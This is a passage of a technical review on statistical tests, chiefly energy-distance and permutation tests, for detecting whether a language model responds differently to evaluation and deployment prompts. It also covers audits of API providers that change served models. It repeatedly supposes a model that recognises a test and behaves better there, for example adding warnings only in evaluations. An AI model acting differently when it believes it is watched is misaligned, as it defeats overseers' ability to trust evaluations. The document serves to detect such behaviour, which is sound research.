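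If the provider returns tokens, an evaluator should compare tokens rather than characters. Gao, Liang and Guestrin had to use characters to compare models that split text into tokens differently, which reduced their test's power. Here the evaluation and deployment prompts go to the same model, so the evaluator doesn't need to use characters.

### Categories and tool choices

Evaluators who care about a few kinds of behaviour can have a judge model, meaning a language model that grades responses, put each response into a category. If the distance is 0 for the same category and 1 for different ones, the energy distance is the sum of the squared differences between the categories' shares:

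D = Σ (p_c − q_c)²

where p_c and q_c are the shares of category c in the two frames. In the earlier case of equal refusal rates but fewer warnings in deployment, suppose the shares of refusals, answers with a warning and answers without one are 30%, 70% and 0% in the evaluation frame, and 30%, 20% and 50% in the deployment frame. Then D = 0² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The price is that the test misses everything that happens within a category.

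A judge that makes the same mistakes in both frames only weakens the test. With two categories and a 10% chance of mislabelling either one, the difference in shares shrinks to 80% of its true size and D to 64%. A judge that reads the frame is a more serious problem, because it may itself respond to signs of an evaluation. If it grades more strictly when the prompt mentions a safety benchmark, identical responses will get different labels, and the test will detect a difference that the evaluated model did not cause.

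The judge should see the responses in random order, each with its task but nothing else that identifies the frame. The response itself can still reveal the frame. To measure how much knowing the frame affects the judge's labels, the evaluator can attach each frame in turn to the same set of responses and count how many labels change.

Agents act by calling software tools, so their responses can be categorized by tool without a judge. Wang and colleagues wrote 20 situations in which several tools would do the same job, such as three ways of sending an email, and drew 50 choices per situation from each model. Their kernel is 1 if two choices come from the same situation and use the same tool, and 0 otherwise. "No call" and "malformed call" also count as choices, so the method doesn't drop any responses. The statistic is a sum over situations, so it shows how much each situation contributes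 to the difference.

This test reported a difference in only 1 of the 15 comparisons with harmless system prompts. The exception was a small model whose tool calls changed format under the longest prompt. But a model's choice between equivalent email tools is weak evidence about its safety, so an evaluator would need situations in which the options differ in ways that matter, such as deleting a database, asking for confirmation or declining.

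### Differences that are real but beside the point

Length affects nearly every text distance. Under Hamming distance, two short responses match at all the positions where both have filler. In Adeola's data, the faithful rewrite's similarity score fell further below the altered copy's as the rewrite got longer. The average gap was 0.12 for the least expanded quarter of rewrites and 0.22 for the most expanded quarter. Formatting and language can also dominate the distance. If one frame leads the model to use bullet points or answer in French, the test may detect little besides that difference.

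Style is harder to separate out. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) found that writing style, as well as topic, affects how widely embeddings scatter. In *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026), the significant correlations with individual kinds of stylistic feature were only about 0.1 to 0.2, and differences in topic may have contributed. *STEB* (2026) is a benchmark for embedding models built to capture style. If a style embedding shows a large difference and a judge's categories show none, the frame has probably changed the style of the responses more than their content.

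Embedding models also have a maximum input length. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* cut texts off at 512 tokens, and text beyond such a limit has no effect on the distance. *STEB* divides long texts into chunks and averages the chunks' embeddings, which includes the whole response but reduces each sentence's influence on the final embedding.

Matching responses on length can remove the effect that the evaluator is looking for. An answer without a warning is shorter because the warning is missing. If the evaluator keeps only responses of similar length, answers that omit the warning in one frame are compared with answers that are short for some other reason in the other. Cutting every response to the same number of tokens can also remove the effect, because warnings often come last. It is usually better to keep every response at full length, report the difference in length separately, and use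 categories to check whether anything else changed.

Responses can also repeat the frame. A model might write "For this benchmark item, the maximum dose is..." or "This looks like a test". Even if the advice is otherwise the same, the response distributions differ, and a text-based test may detect only this wording. The evaluator can delete such passages or replace them with a neutral marker. The same rule has to apply to both samples and cover both frames' wording, since masking only "benchmark" would leave the name of the chat application in place.

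Masking also discards information. A sentence such as "This looks like a test, so I'll include the full warning" is direct evidence of why the behaviour changed, and removing it leaves only the warning. It makes sense to run the test on both the original and the masked text. If either result would count as a finding, the evaluator should halve the threshold for each test from 0.05 to 0.025, because two tests give two chances of a false alarm.

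### Visible reasoning and agent transcripts

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning is often much longer than the answer, so an embedding of the two together mostly reflects the reasoning. The reasoning is also where a model would naturally remark that it may be in a test. Evaluators should therefore test the reasoning and the answer separately. If only the reasoning differs between the evaluation and deployment prompts, the test has found no change in what the user receives.

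Long agent transcripts raise a different problem, because much of the text doesn't come from the model. If an agent opens a file in one frame and not in the other, the file's contents enter one transcript and influence every later step. A distance between whole transcripts then reflects both the model's choices and the text its tools returned. Removing the tool output helps, but the model still made its later choices from different inputs.

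The cleanest way to compare responses is to freeze the transcript just before an important decision, change only the frame, and sample the next action many times. The sampled actions fall into simple categories and follow identical histories, but this method misses effects that build up over many steps. Comparing final outcomes, such as whether the database still exists, captures those effects but yields only one observation per run.

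Tool choices also depend on instructions unrelated to evaluation. When Wang and colleagues added a typical agent framework's instructions to the prompt, their tool-choice test detected a difference for two of six models, although no model's weights had changed. If the deployment prompts come from a real product, the evaluation prompts should therefore include the same framework instructions.

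## Getting a p-value by shuffling labels

An energy distance has no natural scale, so a value of 0.02 in the running example could be strong evidence that the frame matters or an ordinary result of chance, depending on how much the model's responses vary regardless of the frame. A permutation test checks this by randomly reassigning the frame labels many times and counting how often the statistic is at least as large as it was with the true labels.

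### The steps

Take the painkiller question alone, with 50 responses to the evaluation prompt and 50 to the deployment prompt. The evaluator then works through these steps:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of the 100 responses, which gives 4,950 distances.
2. Compute the energy statistic T with the true labels.
3. Put the 100 responses in random order, label the first 50 "evaluation" and the other 50 "deployment", and compute the statistic again.
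4. Repeat step 3 until there are B shuffled values.
5. Report p = (1 + number of shuffled values at least as large as T) / (1 + B).

If B is 999 and 11 of the shuffled values are at least as large as T, then p = 12/1000 = 0.012.

Shuffling the labels only changes whether each distance counts as between frames or within one, so the evaluator can compute the distances once and reuse them, as Stone's package does. The statistic must still be recalculated for every shuffle, so 200 shuffles require 201 calculations, including the one for the original labels. *A permutation-free kernel two-sample test* (2022) describes this repeated calculation as a practical drawback. For language models, generating the responses usually takes far more computation.

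Step 3 shuffles the responses rather than the distances between them. Each response contributes to 99 of the 4,950 distances, so the distances are correlated. Rauba and colleagues warn that shuffling such pairwise scores directly would not give a test with the same guarantee.

### Why the test is exact

The guarantee comes from exchangeability, the condition that reordering the observations leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If the frame has no effect on the painkiller question, all 100 responses are independent draws from one distribution, so the true labelling is no different from a random one. The true value of the statistic is then equally likely to take any rank among the B shuffled values. With B = 999, a p-value of 0.05 or less requires the true value to rank in the top 50 of 1,000, which happens 5% of the time, or less often if there are ties.

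This argument works for any sample size. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that it also works for any statistic, so a poor distance between texts cannot raise the false-alarm rate.

The added 1 in the formula counts the true labelling as one of the possible labellings. Many people leave it out and report the plain fraction of shuffles that reach T. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this raises the false-alarm rate. For a continuous statistic and a threshold of 0.05, the rate becomes 9.5% (2/21) with 20 shuffles and 5.1% (51/1001) with 1,000.

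The excess is small for a single test but can be serious for many. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes, none of which differs between two groups, tested with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 of the plain fractions will be exactly zero, and a p-value of zero stays significant after any correction for multiple testing. An evaluator who tests hundreds of tasks on dozens of models could have the same problem.

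With B random shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(B + 1), which is 0.001 for 999 shuffles. In very small samples, the number of possible labellings sets a higher minimum. The four points 0, 1, 2 and 3 from the earlier example have six labellings with two points in each frame. The unbiased statistic is 2 for the true labelling and its mirror image, {2, 3} against {0, 1}, and −1 for the other four. Two of the six labellings therefore give a statistic as large as the observed one, so p is 2/6, even though the samples don't overlap. The lowest possible p-value is 2/20 with three responses per frame and 2/70 with four, so getting below 0.05 takes at least four per frame. With 50 per frame, there are about 10²⁹ labellings, so in practice only B limits the p-value.

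### The large-sample formula

Statisticians often get p-values from a formula for the distribution of the statistic when the null hypothesis is true. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) give one for the unbiased estimate of MMD². For the unbiased energy distance D̂ between two samples of n independent responses each, it says that as n grows,

n D̂ → 4 Σ λᵢ (Zᵢ² − 1)

where the arrow means that the distributions converge. The Zᵢ are independent standard normal variables, so each Zᵢ² has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and a mean of 1. The weights λᵢ are the variances of the responses' kernel features along separate directions.

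The weights depend on the model's response distribution, which is unknown. They add up to half the average distance between two responses, which the evaluator can estimate easily, but the threshold also depends on how that total is divided among the directions. Suppose the average distance is 0.6 and n is 50. If the model has only two possible responses, there is a single direction and the 5% threshold for D̂ is about 0.068. If it has 101 equally likely responses, all equally far apart, there are 100 equal directions and the threshold is about 0.006.

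Gretton and colleagues describe several ways around this. An evaluator can estimate the weights from the data, or fit a standard curve to the first few moments of the null distribution. A Gamma curve takes little computation to fit but is generally less accurate. Some thresholds hold for any distribution, but they are very conservative. For a Gaussian kernel and 50 responses per frame, one requires the biased MMD² to exceed 0.48, while chance alone produces at most 0.04 on average.

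Shuffling avoids the unknown weights, is exact at any sample size, and needs no extra responses. Gao and colleagues mostly estimated the null distribution by drawing new pairs of samples from the reference model, which requires many more responses. They offer shuffling as an alternative that needs fewer responses but may have less power. The formula's more important weakness here is that it assumes all n responses are independent draws from one distribution, and responses to 20 tasks usually aren't. Shuffling can account for this if the evaluator restricts which labels can be swapped.

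### Three ways to shuffle when there are several tasks

The full example has 20 tasks, with 50 responses to each task in each frame. The evaluator could shuffle labels across all 2,000 responses, shuffle them separately within each task, or swap the labels of all of a task's responses at once.

| Scheme | Null hypothesis | What can cause false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Response-level shuffling | All responses are independent draws from one distribution, pooled over tasks | Different tasks in the two frames, with several responses to each |
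| Within-task shuffling | For each task, the responses in both frames are independent draws from one distribution | Responses to the same prompt that depend on one another |
| Whole-task swapping | Swapping the frames on any task would leave the joint distribution of the responses unchanged | Tasks that depend on one another |

Response-level shuffling suits a design in which every observation has its own randomly drawn task. In Gao and colleagues' test, each observation consists of a prompt drawn at random from a fixed set and one response to it. If the two models are the same, these prompt-response pairs are exchangeable.

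In the running example, the evaluator has instead fixed the number of responses to each task at 50 per frame. The true samples are balanced, but a shuffled sample might have 57 painkiller responses in one frame and 43 in the other. Shuffling therefore adds a difference in task mix between the frames that the true samples don't have. Suppose responses to different tasks are 1.2 apart on average, responses to the same task are 0.5 apart, and the frame has no effect. The unbiased statistic then averages about −0.0013 with the true labels and exactly zero with shuffled labels. As a result, the test rejects too rarely and may miss a real effect.

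Shuffling within each task removes this problem because every shuffled sample has 50 responses to each task. *Doubly Robust Kernel Statistics for Testing Distributional Treatment Effects* (2022) uses the same logic for data sorted into bins, where the test is valid if observations are exchangeable within each bin and independent between bins. The null hypothesis is the task-by-task equation evaluators want to test.

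Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, shuffle labels this way to check whether a model served online has changed. They sum the energy distances computed for each prompt, and shuffle labels only among responses to the same prompt. An evaluator comparing frames can do the same with tasks in place of prompts. The sum gives one p-value for the whole set, so the evaluator doesn't need to correct for 20 separate tests. Leshin and colleagues report the plain fraction of shuffles, so their p-value can be zero. Adding the 1 would prevent this.

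Within-task shuffling still assumes that repeated responses to a prompt are independent. Suppose a provider stores its response to each prompt and returns the stored copy whenever the evaluator sends the prompt again. The 50 responses to the evaluation prompt are then copies of one draw, and the 50 to the deployment prompt are copies of another. Unless the two draws are identical, within-task shuffling will give the smallest p-value possible with B shuffles, even if the frame has no effect. Whole-task swapping remains valid because it keeps the copies together.

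The same principle applies at higher levels of grouping. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) presents a general method for brain-imaging studies, in which several measurements may come from one person and several people from one family. The method uses only rearrangements that preserve the dependence in the data. If the evaluator's 20 tasks are five scenarios with four variants each, and the variants share files or wording, the evaluator should swap the labels for all four variants of a scenario together. This leaves fewer possible rearrangements, which can reduce power.

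Exchangeability has to come from how the evaluator collects the responses. A test can find evidence against it, but *DOMIC* (2026) proves that no procedure can certify it from a single data set, so the evaluator cannot choose the shuffling scheme by testing the data. Each response should start from a fresh context, and the calls for the two frames should run in random order. If all the evaluation prompts ran first and the provider updated the model halfway through, the responses would differ between frames for a reason unrelated to the prompts' wording.

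### A false alarm from different tasks

The most important false alarm arises when the two frames use different tasks. Suppose the frame has no effect, and an evaluator draws a separate random set of m tasks for each frame from the same pool, then collects r responses to each task. Let b be the average distance between responses to different tasks and w the average distance between responses to the same task.

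Every distance between the frames involves two different tasks, so these distances average b. Within a frame, each response has mr − 1 others to pair with. Of these, r − 1 answer the same task and (m − 1)r answer different ones. The average distance within a frame is therefore

[(r − 1)w + (m − 1)rb] / (mr − 1)

Subtracting this from b and doubling the result gives the expected value of the unbiased energy statistic:

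E D̂ = 2(r − 1)(b − w) / (mr − 1)

This is positive whenever r is greater than 1 and responses to the same task are closer together than responses to different tasks, as they nearly always are. The values for b = 1.2 and w = 0.5 are as follows.

| Tasks per frame | Responses per task | Responses per frame | Expected statistic with no frame effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.057 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.069 |
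| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 0.070 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.013 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.0014 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |

With more responses per task, the excess rises towards 2(b − w)/m, which is 0.07 for 20 tasks, and only adding tasks reduces it.

If the evaluator shuffles individual responses, this excess looks like an effect of the frame. The shuffling mixes the 40 tasks across the two frames, so the shuffled values average zero. With 1,000 responses per frame, the large-sample formula gives them a standard deviation of no more than about 0.0034. A true value near 0.069 is about 20 standard deviations above the shuffled average, so the evaluator would almost certainly report a difference. That difference would be real in the sense that 20 tasks produce different text from 20 other tasks, but it would not show whether the model recognises a test.

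Collecting more responses makes this worse. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues note in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) that the power of a permutation test against any fixed difference approaches 1 as the samples grow. Here the fixed difference is between the two sets of tasks. If the frames also drew their tasks from pools with different prompt mixes, that would add a difference that would remain even with more tasks.

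Less extreme clustering also inflates the false-positive rate. In the clustered-data simulations in *Permutation tests under a rotating sampling plan with clustered data* (2020), standard tests of the mean rejected a true null hypothesis as often as 14.2% of the time at a nominal 5% level. Permutation tests that accounted for the clusters rejected it at most 6.4% of the time, which was within simulation error of 5%.

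The equivalent remedy here is to move whole tasks between the frames. Under the null hypothesis, the 40 tasks are independent draws from one pool, so any 20 of them could have been the evaluation tasks. There are about 138 billion ways to choose those 20. Nevalainen, Larocque and colleagues (2018) point out in *Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered Multivariate Data* that clusters can only be swapped with others of the same size, so each task should have the same number of responses.

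Nevalainen and colleagues also show that ignoring clusters can distort a test in either direction. If each cluster belongs entirely to one group, the test underestimates chance variation and rejects too often, as when response-level shuffling is used with different tasks in each frame. If both groups appear within each cluster, the test may overestimate chance variation and reject too rarely, as when response-level shuffling is used with the same 20 tasks in both frames.

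### What repeated responses are worth

Effective sample size expresses the problem as a number of responses. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two responses to the same task on some score, or equivalently the share of the score's variance that comes from differences between tasks. If each of m tasks has r responses, the mr responses estimate an average over the pool of tasks about as precisely as this many independent responses, each to its own random task:

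effective sample size = mr / [1 + (r − 1)ρ]

With 20 tasks, 50 responses to each and ρ = 0.3, the effective sample size is 1,000/15.7, or about 64. Even with unlimited responses per task, it could not exceed m/ρ = 20/0.3, or about 67. At ρ = 1, every response to a task has the same score, so each task counts as one observation.

For distances, the corresponding ρ is (b − w)/b. In the false-alarm example, ρ is 0.58, so the 1,000 responses in each frame provide only as much information as about 34 independent responses.

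Values this high occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 2,400 responses by giving 120 prompts to four models five times each. The intraclass correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the effective sample size was 407. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge the same items repeatedly and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten judgements of an item carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

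Published evaluations rarely give enough detail to make this calculation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The model had answered each prompt five times, for a total of 1,640 responses, but the card did not give the number of harmful responses. Kaur recommends that evaluators state what they are counting and report either ρ or the effective sample size.

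The formula doesn't apply when the same tasks appear in both frames and the question concerns only those tasks. Differences between tasks then affect both frames equally and cancel out. *Who Gets Named* makes this point about its comparison of models. Every model answered every prompt, so grouping by prompt made the comparison more precise, and dividing by the usual factor would have corrected in the wrong direction. In the running example, the 1,000 responses per frame do not shrink to 64 if the test shuffles labels within each task.

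They do shrink if the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about the whole pool of tasks. Those conclusions depend on how much the effect of the frame varies from task to task, and 20 tasks give only 20 observations of that. Some analysts handle clusters with adjusted standard errors, but these need many clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 and puts the real false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 clusters. Whole-task swapping is valid with any number of tasks, but it needs enough of them to reach a small p-value.

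### Swapping whole tasks needs a pooled statistic

When the same tasks appear in both frames, the evaluator flips a coin for each task and, on heads, swaps the evaluation and deployment labels on all of that task's responses. With m tasks, there are 2^m possible labelings.

The sum of per-task energy distances works well with within-task shuffling but is useless here. The energy distance between two samples doesn't depend on their order, so swapping a task's labels changes neither its energy distance nor the sum. Every relabeling gives the same sum as the true labels, and p is always 1. The same happens with any kernel that compares only responses to the same task, such as the one Gao and colleagues used, if it is applied to equal numbers of responses per task.

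The evaluator should instead pool the responses from all tasks and compute a single energy distance between the frames. To see why this works, let δₜ be the mean kernel features of the evaluation responses to task t minus those of the deployment responses. With self-pairs included, the pooled energy statistic is

2 |(1/m) Σₜ δₜ|² = (2/m²) Σₛ Σₜ ⟨δₛ, δₜ⟩

Swapping the labels for task t turns δₜ into −δₜ. The terms with s = t stay the same, and the sum of per-task distances contains only these terms. The terms that compare different tasks change sign when the labels are swapped for only one of the two tasks. When the frame shifts the responses to different tasks in the same direction, these terms are large and positive, which makes the pooled statistic large.

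Swapping the labels on every task reverses all the shifts and gives the same statistic as the true labels. With m tasks, at least two of the 2^m outcomes are therefore as extreme as the data. With 5 tasks, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, so the test cannot reject at the 0.05 threshold, however many responses the evaluator collects. The smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or about 0.031, with 6 tasks and about 0.000002 with 20.

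*FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that configure software environments, applies the same procedure to a simpler statistic, the difference in how many tasks two models complete. Its tasks belong to 14 families whose members share a workspace structure, and the test reverses the sign of the difference for whole families at a time, which gives 16,384 possible outcomes. For Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 24 of these outcomes were at least as extreme as the real difference, so p = 0.0015. For Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, 9,728 were at least as extreme, so p = 0.59.

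A pooled test can miss frame effects that differ from task to task. If the evaluation frame makes the model add a dosage warning on one task and ask for confirmation before deleting a database on another, the two shifts may point in almost unrelated directions in an embedding. The terms that compare the tasks are then close to zero, and swapping the labels of a whole task barely changes the statistic. Shuffling labels within each task and summing the per-task distances can still detect both changes. To use whole-task swapping, the evaluator could compare responses by a judge's category such as "takes a precaution", which would make the two shifts point the same way.

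## How well such tests have detected changes in language models

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run an energy-distance or kernel test on a model's responses to evaluation and deployment prompts. Kaur applied MMD to the prompts but not to the responses. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared responses to the same requests in different frames, but did so by counting refusals or compliance. The published tests on responses either hold the prompts fixed to detect changes in the model, or hold the model fixed and change the prompt in some other way, such as giving the model a role to play. Their results give some idea of how large a change must be for this kind of test to detect it.

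### Checking which model a company serves

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models. A company can cut its costs by quantizing a model (storing its weights with fewer bits) or by serving a cheaper model under the same name. Gao and colleagues designed Model Equality Testing (released in 2024 and published at a conference in 2025) to let customers check for either change using only the responses.

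Let π(x) be the probability of choosing prompt x, P(y | x) the response distribution of the reference model and Q(y | x) that of the company's model. The null hypothesis is that

π(x)P(y | x) = π(x)Q(y | x)

for every prompt x and response y. Because π is the same on both sides, the equation can fail only if the two models respond differently to some prompt in the set. Because the Hamming kernel counts matches only between responses to the same prompt, MMD² is proportional to the average of the values for the individual prompts if all prompts are equally likely.

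Gao and colleagues estimated the test's power by altering five Llama and Mistral models in four ways: three levels of quantization and a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. Each prompt asked the model to continue a 100-character snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages. A test used 25 prompts and 250 responses per model, about 10 per prompt, each at most 50 tokens long. At the 0.05 threshold, the median power across these alterations was 77.4%. Power was much lower for the mildest alteration, fp16, which stores the weights with 16 bits instead of 32.

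The test also detected fine-tuning (further training) more than half the time after only 42 training steps. This held even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia snippets. Among 13 models, the test distinguished every pair with 100% power except pairs within the Llama family. Power was 75% for the small and large versions of Llama 3.1.

These figures may overstate how well the tests would detect a difference between responses to evaluation and deployment prompts. Changing a model's weights tends to affect its responses to everything, so a test can detect the change with almost any prompts. An evaluation cue may change responses only on certain tasks, such as harmful requests, and a test that used Wikipedia snippets could then miss the effect.

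### The 2024 audit and later ones

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (particular models as served by particular companies), covering four Llama models and nine companies. To allow for ordinary differences in precision, they failed an endpoint only if its responses differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's published weights. Eleven endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model.

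On a coding benchmark, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. A large distance did not always mean worse performance, partly because two models can give different wrong answers.

The list of failures is now more than two years old and is weak evidence about the same companies today. DeepInfra's endpoints passed every test in 2024. But in November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored several companies' versions of another model, Kimi K2, and found DeepInfra's the least stable, with a change at nearly every check. The version served by Moonshot, the model's developer, showed no change.

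Other audits have also found frequent changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. None of the companies they contacted confirmed a particular change, but Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly.

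Some differences between endpoints come from ordinary serving settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) examined 36 endpoints for two newer open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Ten of them used weights with about 4 bits, added their own system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. Even a model developer's own endpoint penalized repeated words. Differences caused by such settings, or by Fable 5.1's fallback to older models, could be mistaken for an effect of the evaluation or deployment frame.

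### Repeated checks and e-values

Leshin and colleagues' system, Stability Monitor, checks an endpoint every few hours. Each check sends 800 requests, and the model answers each with only a few tokens. The system turns the summed energy distances into a single p-value by shuffling within prompts.

An hourly test at the 0.05 threshold would produce an average of 1.2 false alarms a day if the endpoint never changed. To limit false alarms, Stability Monitor accumulates evidence with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number calculated from the data that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout from a $1 bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds or worse. Since the payout averages at most $1 under the null hypothesis, it can reach $20 at most 5% of the time.

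If each bet is fair given all earlier results, the bettor can stake all the winnings on the next one, which means multiplying the e-values. When the null hypothesis is true, the running product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however many checks there are. The evaluator can therefore look at the product after every check and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

A p-value can be turned into an e-value with a formula such as

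e = 1 / (2√p)

which averages 1 if p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A p-value of 0.01 becomes 5, 0.04 becomes 2.5, and 1 becomes 0.5. One p-value of 0.04 is then far from enough to report a change, but four in a row give 2.5⁴, or about 39.

Leshin and colleagues do not give the formula they use, and two features of their design could weaken the guarantee. They compare every new set of responses with the same baseline, so an unusual baseline makes all the later p-values too small, and the later bets are no longer fair. Their p-values can also be zero, and the formula above turns a p-value of zero into an infinite e-value. With 999 shuffles, this would happen by chance about once in 1,000 checks, or every six weeks if the checks are hourly.

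To validate Stability Monitor, Leshin and colleagues ran models on their own server, checked them every hour and changed one thing at a time. The system detected a change at the next check when they replaced a Qwen model with a Llama model, upgraded the model version, switched the software that runs the model or quantized the weights from 16 bits to 8. It took 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. There were no false alarms in these trials, but they do not report a long-run false-alarm rate.

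E-values would also suit an evaluator who compares frames and wants to stop collecting responses once the answer is clear. If each batch contains new responses from both frames, the bets stay fair, so multiplying the e-values is valid.

### Changing the prompt instead of the model

Rauba and colleagues keep the model fixed and change the prompt, which is closer to comparing evaluation and deployment prompts. In their method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, they sample equal numbers of responses to the original and changed prompts and embed them. They then compute cosine similarities among the original responses, and between the original responses and the responses to the changed prompt. The statistic is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two sets of similarities, which is zero if the sets have the same distribution and grows as they overlap less. They obtain a p-value by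 shuffling the responses between the two prompts and recomputing both sets.

Unlike the energy distance, this statistic ignores the similarities among the responses to the changed prompt. The result can therefore depend on which prompt counts as the original, so an evaluator would have to decide in advance whether to use the evaluation prompt or the deployment prompt as the original.

In the main experiment, the original prompt was a healthcare question, and the changed prompt first told the model to act in a certain role. Four roles were medical, such as doctor and nurse, and four were non-medical, such as comedian and child. Rauba and colleagues expected only the non-medical roles to change the responses.

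| Models | Significant differences, medical roles | Significant differences, other roles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Seven smaller models | 7 of 28 | 6 of 28 |

The results for the two larger models mostly fit this expectation. The smaller models showed statistically significant differences more often than the one or two times in 28 expected by chance, but no more often for a comedian or a child than for a doctor or a nurse. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the smaller models are less robust to irrelevant changes.

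The test also missed some changes that should be obvious. It found no significant difference when GPT-4 acted as a child or as a robot from the future, perhaps because the samples were too small. None of GPT-4's medical roles produced a significant difference, yet their divergences were between 0.20 and 0.25. The size of a divergence therefore means little without the values from shuffled data for comparison.

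Rauba and colleagues also found that changes were harder to detect when the prompt was longer. This matters for agents, whose prompts may contain many pages of instructions and files and only one line that suggests a test.

In another experiment, they changed details in patient records that should not affect the medical advice, such as the patient's name, and details that should, such as the cholesterol level. They then measured how often the test rejected the null hypothesis for each kind of change. An evaluator could copy this design by including some changes of wording unrelated to evaluation.

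In their work on token importance, Rauba and colleagues run an energy-distance permutation test on responses to two different prompts. This is probably the closest published procedure to a test comparing responses under evaluation and deployment prompts. But their code has two weaknesses discussed earlier. It uses cosine distance by default, and it reports the plain fraction of its 500 shuffles as the p-value.

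### Rivals that use probabilities

A sampled response shows which tokens the model drew but not how likely they were. Some endpoints also return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. To use these, Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly send the single letter "x" and request one token of output. They average each token's log-probability over the requests, compute the mean absolute difference between two sets of these averages, and get a p-value from a permutation test.

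They compared this method with Gao and colleagues' kernel test on 290 altered versions of five models. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the statistic is larger for an altered model than for an unaltered one, which is 0.5 for guessing. AUC was 0.915 for log-probabilities and 0.670 for the kernel test. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities and $146 with the kernel test. The kernel test probably did worse here than in its original simulations because many of the alterations were tiny, such as a single step of fine-tuning.

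Accuracy on 100 algebra questions also beat the kernel test, with an AUC of 0.878, although it used 1,000 responses per model and the kernel test used 250. A test of the whole distribution is therefore not always more sensitive than a single well-chosen score.

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, which connects users to many providers, returned log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) detects changes without them by using prompts for which two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most likely response. A slight change in the model can change which of these tokens it returns. For the same reason, an evaluator might learn more from tasks that a model refuses about half the time than from tasks that it always refuses.

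Kernel and energy tests have particular trouble with changes that affect only some responses. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) considers companies that send a fraction ε of requests to a cheaper model R and the rest to the advertised model P. The responses then come from the mixture Q = (1 − ε)P + εR. The mean embedding moves only a fraction ε of the way from P to R, and the energy distance depends on the square of that movement:

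D(P, Q) = ε² D(P, R)

If the company serves R 10% of the time, the energy distance is 1% of what it would be if the company always served R. The distance shrinks by the same factor when an evaluation frame replaces only one response in ten with something different.

*API-TAIL* reports that an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test had zero power to detect 10% substitution with 200 requests. This was partly because the adaptation raised the threshold to allow for many legitimate settings and used only two responses per prompt. But in a separate check with 10 responses per prompt, power was still zero at 25% substitution.

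API-TAIL's own method uses the published weights to calculate how surprising each response is, adjusts for the temperature and counts the responses that are still very surprising. Counting works better here because a few very unusual responses can push the count over the threshold. With 200 requests, the method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the advertised model.

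An auditor can run a stricter check if it uses the same random seed as the company, the number that determines the model's random draws. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) show in *DiFR* that, with a shared seed, more than 98% of the tokens match those that the auditor computes. Their method distinguishes a 4-bit version of a model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

API-TAIL and DiFR both check whether a response could plausibly have come from a given model with a given prompt. They would not help compare responses under evaluation and deployment prompts, because a model that behaves well in tests and badly in deployment would pass in both. An evaluator who has the weights could instead calculate each response's probability under both prompts. For responses to the evaluation prompt, the average of log P(y | evaluation prompt) − log P(y | deployment prompt) is the Kullback–Leibler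 divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions are equal.

### When the prompts themselves differ

If responses to a fixed set of prompts differ, something about the endpoint has changed. But responses to different prompts will almost always differ at least slightly, whether or not the model recognises a test. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked a small Llama model whether the statistician RA Fisher was great. The model said yes 87.0% of the time, but 94.8% when they reworded the question trivially and put dots in his initials. With about 210 responses to each version, a standard comparison of proportions would detect this difference 80% of the time.

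Gao and colleagues' kernel would fail in a more basic way if an evaluator applied it unchanged. When the two frames share no prompts, MMD² is the sum of the two within-frame averages, which is positive for any model, even one whose responses don't depend on the frame.

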